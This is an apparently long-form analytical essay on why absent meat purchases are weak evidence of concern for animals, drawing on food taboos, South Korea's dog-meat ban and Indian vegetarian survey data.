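A food taboo is a shared rule against eating a given animal, whatever the reason for it. In purchase data, a taboo appears only as an absence of purchases. A Hindu who reveres cows buys no beef, but neither does someone who can't afford it or whose local shop doesn't stock it. Economists call this an identification problem because the data can't show which of several possible causes produced them. Reverence, a belief that the animal is impure, affection for it as a companion, disgust, poverty, lack of supply and the law can each reduce purchases to zero, and only some of these involve concern for the animal.

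### What a missing purchase shows

To apply the choice model for eggs to an animal that some people refuse to eat, we need to add a term, *a*, for how strongly a person objects to eating it. As before, *t* is taste, *p* is price and *m* is the marginal utility of money. The person buys the meat if *t* − *a* is greater than *m* × *p*, so the most they would pay is (*t* − *a*) / *m*. If they don't buy it, we can infer only that this amount is below the price.

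None of the five invented people below buys a meat that sells for $5 a serving.

| Person | *t* | *a* | *m* | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveres the animal | 6 | 50 | 1 | −$44 |
| Finds the meat disgusting | −44 | 0 | 1 | −$44 |
| Is poor | 6 | 0 | 2 | $3 |
| Likes the taste a little | 3 | 0 | 1 | $3 |
| Lives far from any shop that sells it | 8 | 0 | 1 | $8 |

If the price falls to $2, the poor person and the one who likes the taste a little start buying. The person who lives far away would start buying if a shop opened nearby. The other two would refuse the meat even if it were free, and would eat a serving only if paid at least $44. Changes in price and supply can therefore distinguish strong aversions from poverty and scarcity, but no price can distinguish reverence from disgust, because *t* and *a* affect purchases only through their difference.

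Collecting more data hardly helps. Suppose diners choose between a dog dish and a chicken dish at the same price, a dollar counts as one unit of appeal, and none of 10,000 diners picks the dog dish. A developer can be 95% confident that the true share who would pick it is below about 0.03%, which means the dog dish is worth at least $8.11 less to them than the chicken dish. With a million diners and still no dog dishes chosen, that figure rises only to $12.72. The choice model has no best estimate because lowering the dog dish's appeal always improves the fit, so any exact value would come from the developer's assumptions.

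To tell reverence from disgust, a developer would have to look at what people do for the living animal. Someone who reveres cows may give money to a cow shelter or refuse to buy leather, whereas disgust at pork gives nobody a reason to support a pig sanctuary.

### The reasons people give

Under the rules in Leviticus, a land animal is fit to eat only if it has split hooves and chews the cud. Pigs have split hooves but don't chew the cud. Wilkenfeld (1998) points out in *Food Regulation in Biblical Law* that God gives the Israelites no reason for permitting some animals and forbidding others. Soloveichik (2026) notes that traditional Jews have agreed on the rules but disagreed widely about their meaning. The Quran calls the flesh of pigs impure. Many observant Jews and Muslims would say simply that they avoid pork because God forbids it, which doesn't commit them to any view about how much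 a pig matters.

Some scholars find concern for animals in the biblical rules. Milgrom (1992), in *Food and Faith*, argues that they teach reverence for life by restricting which animals people may kill. He rejects the popular theory that the rules were health measures, partly because the ban on eating blood applies to all people, not just Israelites. Wright (1990), in *Observations on the Ethical Foundations of the Biblical Dietary Laws*, had already questioned whether reverence for life was the purpose, as well as Milgrom's view that the tests of hoof and cud came before any abhorrence of the animals that fail them. If the abhorrence came first, the pork taboo began as a low opinion of pigs.

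Even on Milgrom's reading, the rules reflect a concern for animal life in general and don't rank a pig above a permitted sheep. Jewish tradition deals with animals' pain through a separate principle, *tzaar baalei chayim*. *The Civilized Diet*, an essay on a Reform Jewish website, argues that this principle obliges people who eat meat to choose meat produced with the least possible pain. A Jewish shopper may therefore care a great deal about pigs for reasons unrelated to the pork taboo.

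The beef taboo among many Hindus is different, because they say the cow is sacred. In one tradition, the goddess Kamadhenu appears as a cow who grants wishes. Sinhalese Buddhists in Sri Lanka have given another reason, that it is ungrateful to kill an animal whose milk and labour support a family. Both reasons express regard for the cow, though not necessarily for how she lives. A household can revere cows and still buy milk without asking how the dairy treats them. The regard may also not extend to other species, as India's large trade in buffalo meat suggests.

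Most Indian states also ban the slaughter of cows, so low beef sales there partly reflect the law. Not all Indians share the taboo. The anthropologist James Staples describes the meaning of beef in India as highly contested. In some settings, eating it is a sign of cosmopolitan sophistication, while in others people condemn it as defiling and a threat to the Hindu majority. Activists from the Dalit castes, which higher castes have long treated as untouchable, call opposition to beef eating "cultural fascism".

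In Britain and the United States, people who refuse dog meat usually think of dogs as companions. Islamic law forbids the meat of predatory land animals, including dogs, for reasons unrelated to companionship. A shopper in Manchester and one in Riyadh may both never buy dog meat, but purchase data can't show that their reasons differ. Germans commonly ate dog in the early twentieth century and had done so in earlier crises, but Germany has banned dog meat since 1986. A system trained on purchases from a year when Germans ate dog out of hunger would have wrongly inferred that they were indifferent to dogs.

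Horse is an ordinary meat in Kazakhstan, Japan, Italy and France, but people in English-speaking countries rarely eat it. *Disgust and aversion of food*, a page from the Swiss food museum Alimentarium, lists it among the taboo foods of Germanic culture. Where people ride horses and name them, refusing to eat them probably does express concern for horses in that role, but it doesn't show that a horse can suffer more than a cow.

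Insects are the clearest case of a food taboo that doesn't reflect concern for the animal. Most Western shoppers find them disgusting, and few shops sell them. Jewish and Islamic law forbid most insects but allow certain locusts. Hardly anyone who refuses to eat crickets does so for the crickets' sake. If a system counted every missing purchase as a sign of concern, Westerners would appear to care more about crickets than about hens. Vegans who avoid honey often do so out of concern for bees, but purchase records don't distinguish them from people who dislike honey.

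### South Korea's dog-meat law

South Korea will fully ban the dog meat trade from 7 February 2027, under a law its parliament passed in January 2024. The law covers breeding and slaughtering dogs for food and distributing or selling the meat. *Legal Study on Dog Meat Ban Act and Its Challenges* (Sung, 2024) gives the penalties as up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won (about $22,000) for slaughter, and up to two years or 20 million won for breeding or selling. Sung does not list eating dog as an offence, so the law works by cutting off supply.

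The dog meat trade has nearly gone already. On 21 September 2026, 198 of 1,537 registered farms were still open. They held an estimated 7,600 dogs, compared with 468,000 on farms in August 2024 (Ko 2026, *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*).

Purchase data on dog meat were poor even before the ban. One law classed dogs as farmed livestock, but the law on slaughter and meat inspection didn't mention them, so the trade operated outside the inspection system. *Dog Meat in Korea* (Kim, 2008) does cite an estimate that the trade was worth two billion dollars.

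Surveys give a better idea of what Koreans thought. In December 2021, the government asked 3,000 adults about dog meat. Sung reports that 85.5% said they didn't eat it, but only 55.8% thought the practice should end. At least 29.7% therefore didn't eat dogs but didn't say that others should stop. A system that treated not buying dog meat as support for protecting dogs would have misjudged these people. *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that support for a ban had passed 80% in another survey by early 2024, and that nearly 95% of respondents had eaten no dog in the previous year.

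Purchases made during the phase-out are misleading too. The government paid farmers up to 600,000 won per dog if they closed early and as little as 225,000 won if they waited. To collect the money, a farmer had to have no animals left. Korea JoongAng Daily's *As dog meat ban nears in Korea, canines still require rescue* reports that about 97% of the roughly 394,000 dogs on closed farms were "shipped out", an official term that covers sale for slaughter. Only 623 were adopted. The newspaper also describes panic selling in mid-2025, after which the price rose to $1,000 a dog. A system that ignored prices might infer that Koreans cared less about dogs when the meat was cheap in 2025 and more when it was expensive in 2026.

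From February 2027, South Korea's ban will end legal sales of dog meat, so purchase data will no longer show the demand that remains. Most of the people who still want it are old, and some believe that dog meat stew restores their strength. Teo (2026), in *South Korea's dog meat restaurants face their final 'dog days'*, links the custom to traditional medicine and poverty. Many restaurants have switched to black goat stew, so a model might also infer a growing taste for goat when the ban caused the increase in sales.

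A developer can avoid the worst error by removing dog meat from the model's options after that date, so that the model treats it as unavailable rather than unwanted. The vote in parliament is better evidence of concern than the missing sales. According to Sung, the law's stated purpose is to promote respect for life and harmony between people and animals, though it protects dogs and changes nothing for pigs and chickens.

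### Where taboos come from

The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that people find things dirty when they don't fit the categories of their culture. Hendel and Olyan explain in *Beyond Purity and Danger* that Douglas used the animals that fit badly to work out the categories behind Israel's worldview. The pig is unclean because it has the hooves of a proper farm animal but doesn't chew the cud. On this account, the pork taboo protects an idea of order and has little to do with the pig itself.

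Douglas later changed her mind. Samuel's *Appreciating the Ecological Principles of Leviticus* quotes her later view that God's love for animals lies behind the laws against eating and touching their corpses. On that reading, the same taboo expresses compassion. A scholarly note in the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Ideology in Stone* finds her earlier interpretation closer to the reality of ancient Israelite society. Since Douglas herself read the same verses in both ways, a model is unlikely to recover their moral content from the fact that someone buys no bacon.

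Marvin Harris, another anthropologist, explained taboos by their practical benefits. He argued that India's beef taboo protects cattle, which pull ploughs, give milk and supply dung for fuel. A family that eats its cattle in a drought can't farm when the rain returns. In the dry Middle East, the pork taboo discourages people from raising pigs, which need shade and water, compete with people for food and give neither milk nor wool. On this account, neither taboo depends on what the animal feels, and the beef taboo would lose its purpose once farmers bought tractors, as would the pork taboo once shops sold imported pork.

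The geographer Frederick Simoons, who criticised Harris's theory in 1979, gave more weight to historical factors: religious ideas, contact between peoples and the wish of one group to set itself apart from another. A taboo with such origins can reflect real concern for an animal, as when a belief in non-violence spreads, but it can also reflect contempt for neighbours who eat the animal.

In *Meat Is Good to Taboo* (2003), Daniel Fessler and Carlos Navarrete compared food taboos across 78 cultures and found that meat is the main target, although people prize it. They connect this to the risk of catching disease from meat, which makes people quick to feel disgust at it. This disgust protects the eater, and it can become a taboo as people pick up aversions from one another and come to regard eating what most of them avoid as wrong.

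However, people who find meat disgusting may also care about animals. Neuroscience News' *Disgust, Not Taste, Drives Vegetarian Meat Avoidance* describes a study in which vegetarians rejected meat with the kind of disgust that meat eaters feel towards human flesh. An earlier study, summarised in Faunalytics' *Disgust Sensitivity And Meat Consumption*, concluded that when people avoid meat for moral reasons, their moral beliefs cause their disgust. If that is right, a developer couldn't tell from a shopper's disgust at meat whether the shopper cared about animals.

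These theories mostly concern how taboos began, and people can keep a rule for reasons its founders never had. The anthropologist Frank Korom says the long academic dispute over India's sacred cattle seems to have little bearing on the average Hindu. Someone who feeds an old cow out of devotion cares about that cow, even if Harris was right that the taboo arose because farmers needed cattle for ploughing. A system that needs to know what people value now would do better to ask them than to choose between Harris and Simoons.

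### People who refuse to name a price

Asking people how much they would pay works badly because some people think it wrong to put a price on an animal's life or suffering, and standard methods don't handle their answers well. The American egg buyers who refused any saving in return for lifting the cage bans may have held this view.

Frey and Pirscher (2018) studied such refusals in Halle, Germany, in *Willingness to pay and moral stance*. They asked people, mostly contacted through a university mailing list, how much more they would pay for four improvements. One was to raise the male chicks that egg producers kill on their first day because they lay no eggs. For this, respondents said they would pay an average of €1.05 more for six eggs that normally cost €1.32.

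Before calculating this, the researchers excluded 325 vegetarians and vegans, about a fifth of those who completed the survey, because the questions concerned products they didn't eat. That makes sense for a study of egg buyers, but it makes the result a worse measure of how much people in Halle value chicks, because it leaves out many of those who probably care most. The survey could have included them by asking about a tax or a donation.

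Frey and Pirscher then examined people who offered nothing for at least one improvement and gave certain reasons for refusing. Depending on the question, 16–20% of this group chose the answer that animal welfare is a moral question, compared with about 7–9% of the whole sample. Only 2–5% of the group said that animal welfare was not a goal for them. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected the group by people's reasons, and indifference did not qualify. But the answers show that an offer of zero can come from a moral objection.

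The usual ways of handling people who refuse to name a price all fail. Suppose 90 people would each pay €1.00 for a better life for chicks and ten refuse to name any price. Leaving out the ten gives an average of €1.00, as if they agreed with everyone else. Counting them as zeros gives €0.90, so the people who object most strongly make chicks seem less valuable. Assigning them €1,000 each to reflect how strongly they feel gives €100.90, almost all of which comes from an invented number.

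Removing unusually high offers causes a similar problem. About a quarter of Frey and Pirscher's respondents made at least one such offer. For the chicks, this group would pay €2.44 on average and everyone else €0.56, so excluding the high bidders would cut the overall average almost in half.

Someone who thinks no discount could justify killing chicks may stop buying eggs, and their purchases then look the same as those of someone with an egg allergy. In the choice model, no finite value of *a* can represent an objection that no price could overcome. A system could treat the refusal as a constraint and remove the option before comparing prices, but it would then need to specify whether the constraint applies only to that person or to everyone. A Muslim who won't eat pork at any price usually isn't asking everyone else to give it up, whereas someone who refuses to put a price on killing chicks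 may want the killing to stop everywhere.

### Counting a taboo as a preference

The simplest argument for counting a taboo is that people want to follow it. A system that serves people should respect that wish, whether it comes from reverence, obedience or disgust, just as it would respect a dislike of mushrooms. This approach works well for deciding what to offer someone for dinner. It treats a Hindu's taboo on beef and a Muslim's taboo on pork equally, without having to explain the origin of either.

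Counting a food taboo as a preference works less well for deciding how much an animal matters. In a hypothetical town, 80 people avoid pork because of a taboo and 20 buy it. Those 20 would each pay $0.50 more for pork from pigs that lived well. The other 80 never face that choice, so purchase data put the value of better treatment at $0.50. If the 80 would each give $2.00 to improve pigs' lives, the town's true average is $1.70. If they would give nothing, it is $0.10. Counting the taboo as a preference against eating pork doesn't correct the estimate, because it doesn't show how much those 80 people value better treatment of pigs.

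A developer could ask the 80 directly, but some of them might say that pigs are filthy and deserve nothing. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that preferences about what other people should receive should not count in the same way as preferences about one's own life. That would exclude contempt for pigs, but also a Hindu's wish that cows be safe and a British shopper's concern for hens, since none of these is about the person's own life.

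The economist John Harsanyi excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those based on malice or envy. Under his rule, the concern for cows and hens would count, but a wish to see pigs suffer would not. Most people who think pigs are unclean wish them no harm, however, so their low opinion of pigs would still count. To exclude it, a developer would have to decide that impurity is a bad reason to give an animal less weight. That may well be correct, but it is a moral judgment about reasons, which treating taboos as plain preferences was meant to avoid.

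### Counting a taboo as evidence

A taboo might also deserve weight because the people who follow it have noticed something true about the animal. There is some support for this idea in South Korea, where opinion turned against eating dogs as more people came to live with them. Nearly 5.9 million households there now keep a companion animal. Living with a dog is a good way to learn that it can be afraid, bored or attached to someone. On this view, a protective taboo reflects experience that a shopper choosing among packets of meat doesn't have.

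Koreans learned about dogs by bringing them indoors, though, and few have lived with a pig, so the lack of a similar taboo on pork isn't evidence that pigs feel less. The Korean Dog Meat Association made a related point in a headline Sung cites: "Chickens are small and cute, so are we not supposed to eat them?" The association meant this as a defence of eating dogs, but someone who accepts the comparison could equally conclude that chickens deserve protection.

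Taboos based on contempt for an animal are poor evidence of its value. Whether a pig chews the cud has no bearing on whether it can suffer. If Harris was right, the pork taboo contains information about water and grain, and if Fessler and Navarrete were right, it contains information about disease. Neither explanation gives a reason to value pigs less. The same objection applies to protective taboos, since a rule that began as a way to save plough animals was not based on a discovery about cows' minds. A defender can reply that, whatever the rule's original purpose, people who have cared for cows over many generations may since have learned something about them. That is plausible for farmers who know the animals, but much less so for city dwellers who inherited the rule.

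The number of people who follow a taboo also adds less evidence than it appears to. If a million people avoid an animal because their parents did, a developer should treat that as closer to one observation than to a million. A smaller group whose members changed their minds after living with the animal could provide better evidence.

### Counting a taboo out of respect for a group

A taboo may be part of how a community understands itself, and members can feel insulted when others ignore it. People can respect a taboo without sharing the belief behind it. In Kudus, a town on the Indonesian island of Java, most people are Muslims, whose religion allows beef, but they follow a local taboo against eating it to avoid offending Hindus. Their purchase data would wrongly make it look as if they revered cows.

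Respecting the taboo on pork means that a system shouldn't put pork in a Muslim patient's hospital meal or mock the rule. The system doesn't need to agree that pigs are impure, and giving pigs less weight would do nothing for the patient.

Protective taboos raise a harder problem. People who believe cows are sacred don't want anyone to kill them, so they may reasonably say that avoiding beef themselves isn't enough. But a system that acts on that objection restricts people who don't share the belief. The Dalit activists whom Staples describes see opposition to beef eating as an imposition by more powerful Hindus. A developer who adopted "the Hindu view" of cows would be taking one side of a dispute among Indians.

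Respect for culture can also favour killing animals. The old people who travel to Moran Market, near Seoul, for dog stew have a food tradition too, and they are now a small minority. If we give a taboo extra weight because it is part of a tradition, it is hard to see why we should give a customary dish none. One possible reply is that the dog, unlike a recipe, has interests. This seems a good reason to side with the dog, but it appeals to the dog's welfare, not to respect for a group.

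A system that plans school meals can respect every pupil's taboo by recording which animals each pupil won't eat, without estimating how much any animal matters. It needs that estimate if it replaces pork with chicken for the whole school. At average yields of about 87 kilograms of meat per pig and 1.9 per chicken, replacing one pig takes about 46 chickens, and a taboo against pork doesn't show whether that is better or worse for animals.

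## Vegetarian traditions and whether they should count

Someone who refuses pork may eat chicken instead, but a vegetarian refuses both. A vegetarian tradition therefore looks like a better guide than a taboo on one meat to how much animals matter. The largest such traditions come from India, where Jains, Hindus and Buddhists have argued about meat for more than two thousand years. All three religions teach *ahimsa*, or non-harm, but their followers disagree about what it requires. Some of their reasons for avoiding meat concern the animal, and others concern the person who eats it.

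### Non-harm, rebirth and purity

Jains apply non-harm most strictly. The *Acaranga Sutra*, one of their oldest scriptures, forbids killing or tormenting any living creature. Jain thinkers sort living things by how many senses they have. In this scheme, plants have only touch, worms can also taste, ants can also smell, bees can also see, and fish, birds and mammals can also hear. Monks and nuns try not to harm any of them. Lay Jains accept some harm to plants but try not to kill anything with two or more senses.

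This ranking puts a hen and a pig in the same class, but a developer could not use it to work out how many chickens one pig is worth, and Jain teaching is to kill neither. In another early Jain text, the *Sutrakritanga*, a group of ascetics explain that they kill one elephant a year and live on its meat to spare many smaller lives. A Jain answers that they are still guilty of killing.

Jains also practise non-harm for their own benefit. They believe that harming others binds karma, a fine kind of matter, to the soul and keeps the soul in the cycle of rebirth.

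Hindu teaching on meat changed over time. The Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, describe people sacrificing and eating bulls, horses, rams and goats. The *Manusmriti*, a law book about two thousand years old, has 25 verses against eating meat and three that defend it in sacrifices. It argues that nobody can get meat without injuring a living being, so anyone who thinks about how people tie up and kill animals should stop eating them. It blames everyone who permits the killing, butchers the animal, or buys, sells, cooks, serves or eats the meat. Another verse uses a pun on *mamsa*, the Sanskrit word for meat, to warn that the animal I eat in this life will eat me (*mam sa*, "me he") in the next.

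Many Hindus also think that meat pollutes the body and clouds the mind, and that they should offer their deity only vegetarian food. But some worshippers of the goddess still sacrifice goats, and the Rajputs, a warrior caste, traditionally saw meat as a source of the strength they needed to rule. According to UCLA's *Vegetarianism in India*, Vaishnavas, who worship Vishnu, are the strictest vegetarians among Hindus.

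The first Buddhist precept is not to kill, and an early text lists selling meat among the trades that lay followers should avoid. Yet in the Pali scriptures, which Buddhists in Sri Lanka and much of Southeast Asia follow, the Buddha lets monks eat meat that people give them. They must refuse it only if they have seen, heard or suspected that someone killed the animal for them. When the Buddha's cousin Devadatta asked him to ban meat and fish for monks, he declined.

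In the *Lankavatara Sutra*, a later text that shaped East Asian Buddhism, the Buddha condemns all meat eating. One reason he gives is that every animal has been a member of one's family over countless rebirths. Another, close to modern economics, is that people kill animals for money, so if nobody ate meat, nobody would kill animals to sell it. Chinese monks and nuns are vegetarian, while most Japanese and Tibetan Buddhists eat meat. Many Tibetans prefer yak to fish or chicken because one death feeds more people, much the same reason the elephant-eating ascetics gave.

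### Milk and eggs

Most Hindu and Jain vegetarians drink milk but avoid eggs, whereas many Western vegetarians eat both. The usual reasoning is that milking a cow doesn't kill her, while an egg could have become a chick. (Most eggs on sale today are unfertilised and couldn't have.)

But dairy farming involves killing. A cow or buffalo gives milk only after she has had a calf, and about half of calves are male. Indian farmers keep buffaloes mainly for milk, and the country's buffalo meat comes largely from the same herds. A household that has never bought meat can therefore help pay for farms that send animals to slaughter. Some Jains, especially in Britain and North America, have given up dairy for this reason, while others regard milk as a gift that an owner can take humanely.

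An AI system that treated buying as approval might wrongly conclude from shopping records that Indian vegetarians care less than other Indians about dairy animals, because people drink more milk in the states where vegetarianism is more common. It would also be wrong to treat vegetarians' silence about dairy as a considered judgment that dairy animals live well. People wrote the old texts for villages with a few cows and had no reason to discuss how a large dairy should house its buffaloes.

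### How many Indians are vegetarian

The best-known figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Religion and food* (2021), in which 39% of Indian adults said they were vegetarian. Another 42% said they ate meat but avoided certain kinds, or avoided it on certain days, so 81% limited meat in some way. Local interviewers surveyed 29,999 adults face to face in 17 languages between late 2019 and early 2020, according to IDR's *How India thinks about religion* (2021).

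The share of people who called themselves vegetarian varied by religion. It was 92% among Jains, 59% among Sikhs, 44% among Hindus, 25% among Buddhists, 10% among Christians and 8% among Muslims. Doctrine doesn't fully explain these figures. Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, rejected vegetarianism, but most Sikhs in the survey called themselves vegetarian. Among Hindus, the share ranged from 71% in the north to 18% in the east.

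Pew's interviewers let people decide what "vegetarian" meant. Surveys that ask about specific foods give lower figures for vegetarianism. Natrajan and Jacob (2018), in *'Provincialising' Vegetarianism*, compared three national surveys. Data For India's *Meat consumption in India* reports a newer round of one of them, the National Family Health Survey.

| Survey | Who counts as vegetarian | Share |
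|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2019–20 | Adults who say they are | 39% |
| National Sample Survey, 2011–12 | People in households that ate no meat, fish or eggs for 30 days | 37% |
| National Family Health Survey, 2005–06 | People who say they never eat meat, fish or eggs | 25% |
| India Human Development Survey, 2011–12 | People in households where nobody eats "non-vegetarian" food | 23% |
| National Family Health Survey, 2019–21 | People aged 15–49 who have never eaten meat, fish or eggs | 20% |

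Eggs explain little of the gap. When Natrajan and Jacob counted egg eaters as vegetarians, the estimates rose by only three or four percentage points. Timing is also an unlikely explanation, because Pew and the 2019–21 health survey questioned people at about the same time. Many Indians who call themselves vegetarian have therefore probably eaten meat or fish at least once. Some may have given it up, and others may still eat it now and then.

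Natrajan and Jacob think even the lower figures were too high, because people hide meat eating from interviewers. They put the true share of vegetarians closer to 20%, but that number is their judgment, and they measured concealment only for beef. India's beef supply, estimated from production and trade, was 2.74 times the amount households reported eating, while the ratio for chicken was 1.40. They treated 1.40 as the normal error in such comparisons and attributed the rest of the beef gap to concealment. On that basis, about 15% of Indians ate beef, twice the 7.5% who reported it.

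This is good evidence that people hide eating beef, but it doesn't show that self-described vegetarians secretly eat chicken. Someone who hides eating beef may still admit to eating chicken, and so wouldn't be counted as a vegetarian. The method can't detect hidden chicken eating, since it assumes that the gap for chicken is ordinary error. The health survey's later figure of 20% matches their estimate, but it also relies on what people tell interviewers, and meat eating had become more common since 2006.

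Natrajan and Jacob also found that more than half of Muslims in West Bengal, Assam and Kerala reported eating beef, compared with 7% in Rajasthan. They attribute much of the difference to fear. They doubt that supply explains it, because reported beef eating was lower in states with more cattle and buffaloes per Muslim. But the number of live cattle is a poor measure of how much beef is on sale where slaughtering them is illegal. Muslims in Rajasthan may hide that they eat beef, or they may eat less of it.

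Researchers could test for hidden meat eating with a list experiment. They would show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "I ate meat last month". Each person would report only how many were true. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who ate meat, without anyone having to admit to it.

### What purchase records would show

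Purchase records don't depend on what people tell interviewers, but they make people who can't afford meat look vegetarian. The National Sample Survey, which covers the last 30 days, is the survey most like a month of shopping data. It found that 37% of people were vegetarian, while the Human Development Survey found 23% in the same period. If both were accurate, more than a third of the people who looked vegetarian over a month ate meat or lived with someone who did.

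Household records can also hide real vegetarians. Natrajan and Jacob report that among more than 39,000 couples in the 2005–06 health survey, both partners ate meat in 65%, neither did in 20%, only the husband did in 12%, and only the wife did in 3%. So about 28% of the vegetarians in these couples had a partner who ate meat. If that partner ate meat at home, a system would miss the vegetarian because the household's shopping would include meat. If the partner ate it only in restaurants, both would look vegetarian from their groceries.

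Purchases are also hard to interpret when Indians avoid meat only on certain days. Suppose a family eats chicken twice a week but never on Tuesdays, out of devotion to the god Hanuman. Abstaining is slightly inconvenient for the family, but it eats as many chickens as it would have otherwise. A system using daily sales data might mistake the drop every Tuesday for a concern for chickens that comes and goes.

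### Caste and wealth

In India, vegetarianism is more common among higher castes. In the Human Development Survey, 66% of Brahmins, traditionally the priestly caste, were vegetarian, compared with 32% of other high-ranking castes. The share was 31% among the Other Backward Classes, a large official category of disadvantaged castes. It was 13% among the Scheduled Castes, or Dalits, and 8% among the Scheduled Tribes, India's Indigenous peoples. Region can matter even more. In the National Sample Survey, 74% of the Scheduled Castes in Punjab were vegetarian, but only 1% in West Bengal.

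Richer Indians are less likely to eat meat, although meat eating usually grows with income. Zee News' *Non Vegetarian Population* reports that 83% of the poorest women and 64% of the richest eat meat, fish or eggs, as do 92% of the poorest men and 79% of the richest. Rukmini S (2026) suggests in *Getting meatier* that caste and religion explain this, because Jains and the higher castes are both richer than average and more often vegetarian.

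Wealth may also affect castes differently. An article on the website of NRAI, India's restaurant trade association, reports that higher-caste Indians eat meat less often as they get richer, while lower-caste Indians eat it more often. If so, no single income correction would work for both groups. The Wire reports that the richest fifth of urban households spend less on meat than the two fifths just below them, even in absolute terms. A system trained on those households' purchases could easily mistake an effect of caste for an effect of wealth.

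Wealth weighting, which gives people with more money more influence, would favour vegetarians within India, but only slightly. In Natrajan and Jacob's figures, vegetarians spend 9% more per person than meat eaters in the National Sample Survey and 20% more in the Human Development Survey. By comparison, the richest 5% of urban Indians spend about 12 times as much a month as the poorest 5% of rural Indians, according to official figures that Informist reports.

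Worldwide, the effect is reversed, because India has 18% of the world's people but about 4% of its household spending. The next table combines those shares with the two surveys. The surveys are older than the spending figures, so the results are approximate.

| Influence of Indian vegetarians | Each person counts equally | Each dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Within India, National Sample Survey | 36.9% | 38.9% |
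| Within India, Human Development Survey | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Worldwide, National Sample Survey | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Worldwide, Human Development Survey | 4.2% | 1.1% |

Correcting for wealth only among Indians would slightly reduce the influence of Indian vegetarians, while correcting for wealth worldwide would roughly quadruple their influence. Both corrections have the same purpose, so a developer should not choose between them based on whether vegetarians gain. Neither correction would give vegetarians any influence if the system learns only from meat sales, because they buy no meat.

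### The case for counting these traditions

The argument for giving weight to vegetarian traditions is that many people hold their view, that it rests on long reflection, and that following it requires sacrifices that purchase data don't record.

Applied to India's whole population, the estimates of 20% and 39% amount to about 290 million and 570 million people. But the lower figure counts people who don't eat meat, and some of them may have no view about whether killing animals is wrong. They may also have learned the habit from their parents, in which case, as with food taboos, each person shouldn't be counted as having made a separate judgment.

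The second premise is more plausible for the traditions' scholars than for their followers. The scriptures contain real arguments, including answers to opponents, such as the Jain reply to the ascetics who ate elephants, but most vegetarians have probably never studied them. An essay in Scroll.in argues that vegetarians in India mostly follow everyday norms and choose their diet less deliberately than those in the West. That seems a weak objection by itself, because most people also inherited the belief that torture is wrong, and inheriting it doesn't make the belief any worse.

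A more serious difficulty is that long reflection led to different conclusions. Jains, most Vaishnavas and Chinese monks concluded that nobody should eat meat, while the monks who follow the Pali scriptures concluded that eating it can be blameless. They agree that killing an animal for food is a harm that needs a justification, so long reflection supports that claim much better than it supports a ban on meat. Even this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jains, Hindus and Buddhists debated and borrowed from one another. The Pythagoreans of ancient Greece also avoided meat, but they too believed in rebirth.

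A vegetarian who would get $6 worth of pleasure from a $4 serving of chicken gives up $2 of benefit each time they refuse it, or $312 a year at three servings a week. Someone who pays $1.50 extra for a weekly carton of cage-free eggs gives up $78 a year, yet only the egg buyer's choice shows up in the sales data as evidence of concern.

However, people who have never eaten meat may not want it, and then refusing it is no sacrifice. They may even save money, since lentils are cheaper than chicken. The premise fits people who find the smell of meat sickening far less well than people who gave up meat they liked. Avoiding meat can also limit people's social lives. Only 39% of Hindu vegetarians and 11% of Jain vegetarians told Pew that they would eat in the home of a friend or neighbour who isn't vegetarian. Two-thirds of Jains also avoid root vegetables such as onions and garlic, because pulling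 up the root destroys the plant. These people clearly take their rules seriously, but the meals they miss don't show how much of their motive is concern for animals.

### When the reasons concern the eater

A vegetarian who fears pollution or a bad rebirth may not be thinking about the animal. *Compassion and contamination* (Ruby, Heine and colleagues, 2013) found some evidence of this. In the first study, white American vegetarians were more concerned about animal welfare than white American meat eaters, but Indian vegetarians and meat eaters did not differ significantly on this. In the second study, Indian vegetarians were more likely than Indian meat eaters to believe that eating meat is polluting, and cared more about purity, authority and loyalty to their group.

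The first result comes from only 119 Indians, all recruited through an online job site, according to Faunalytics' *Compassion Vs. Contamination*. A sample that small could miss a real difference, and Indians who do paid online tasks in English aren't typical of the country. Finding no gap between vegetarians and meat eaters also doesn't show that neither group cares about animals. If non-harm is a common ideal across Indian society, meat eaters may share it and eat meat anyway. The study does suggest that a developer can't infer an Indian's concern for animals from their diet as easily as an American's.

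Defenders of the traditions have a good answer about rebirth. In the *Manusmriti*, the animal eats its eater in the next life because the eater did something wrong. This threat makes sense only if the killing was already wrong, just as a prison sentence for assault assumes that assault harms someone. A person who obeys out of fear may care little about the animal, but the rule still protects it because killing it is wrong. Purity is harder to defend in this way, because if meat pollutes whoever touches it, however the animal died, then the animal's suffering plays no part in the rule.

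A developer could try to keep only the reasons that don't depend on religious belief. One argument in the *Lankavatara Sutra* depends on animals having once been our relatives, but its point about paying people to kill doesn't. Neither does the *Manusmriti*'s appeal to the injury that animals suffer. But it would be unfair to discount a Hindu's belief in rebirth without also discounting the extra that some shoppers pay for cage-free eggs because they wrongly think the eggs are more nutritious.

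A drawback of this approach is that once a developer keeps only the arguments that stand without the tradition, the number of people who follow the tradition no longer adds much. The argument from injury is as good with one supporter as with 290 million. The numbers are still evidence that living by it is not too demanding for ordinary people, since whole communities have done so for centuries.

### Pressure from caste and law

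Some Indians avoid meat because others make it hard or dangerous to eat. The towns of Rishikesh and Palitana ban its sale, so local shopping records don't show who would buy it if they could. Another article in Scroll.in describes meat eaters in Mumbai struggling to rent or buy flats because owners say the smell of their cooking would pollute the neighbours' homes. The Tribune's *Veg diplomacy offers food for thought* notes that mobs have lynched people merely suspected of smuggling cows for slaughter.

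Natrajan and Jacob found that 29% of women and 20% of men were vegetarian in the 2005–06 health survey, as were 70% of Sikh women and 36% of Sikh men. They hypothesize that men can eat meat outside the home with less blame, while families expect women to keep up the tradition. If they are right, it would be a mistake to treat every vegetarian woman's diet as evidence that she values animals.

Purchases of forbidden foods also respond to politics. Atkin, Colson-Sihra and Shayo (2021), in *How Do We Choose Our Identity?*, applied revealed preference to foods such as beef and pork, which some Indian groups forbid and others allow. They found that consumption of these foods responds to a group's status, conflict between groups and the cost of following the group's rules. So if beef sales fall after a riot, people may be showing loyalty to their community without having changed their minds about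 cows.

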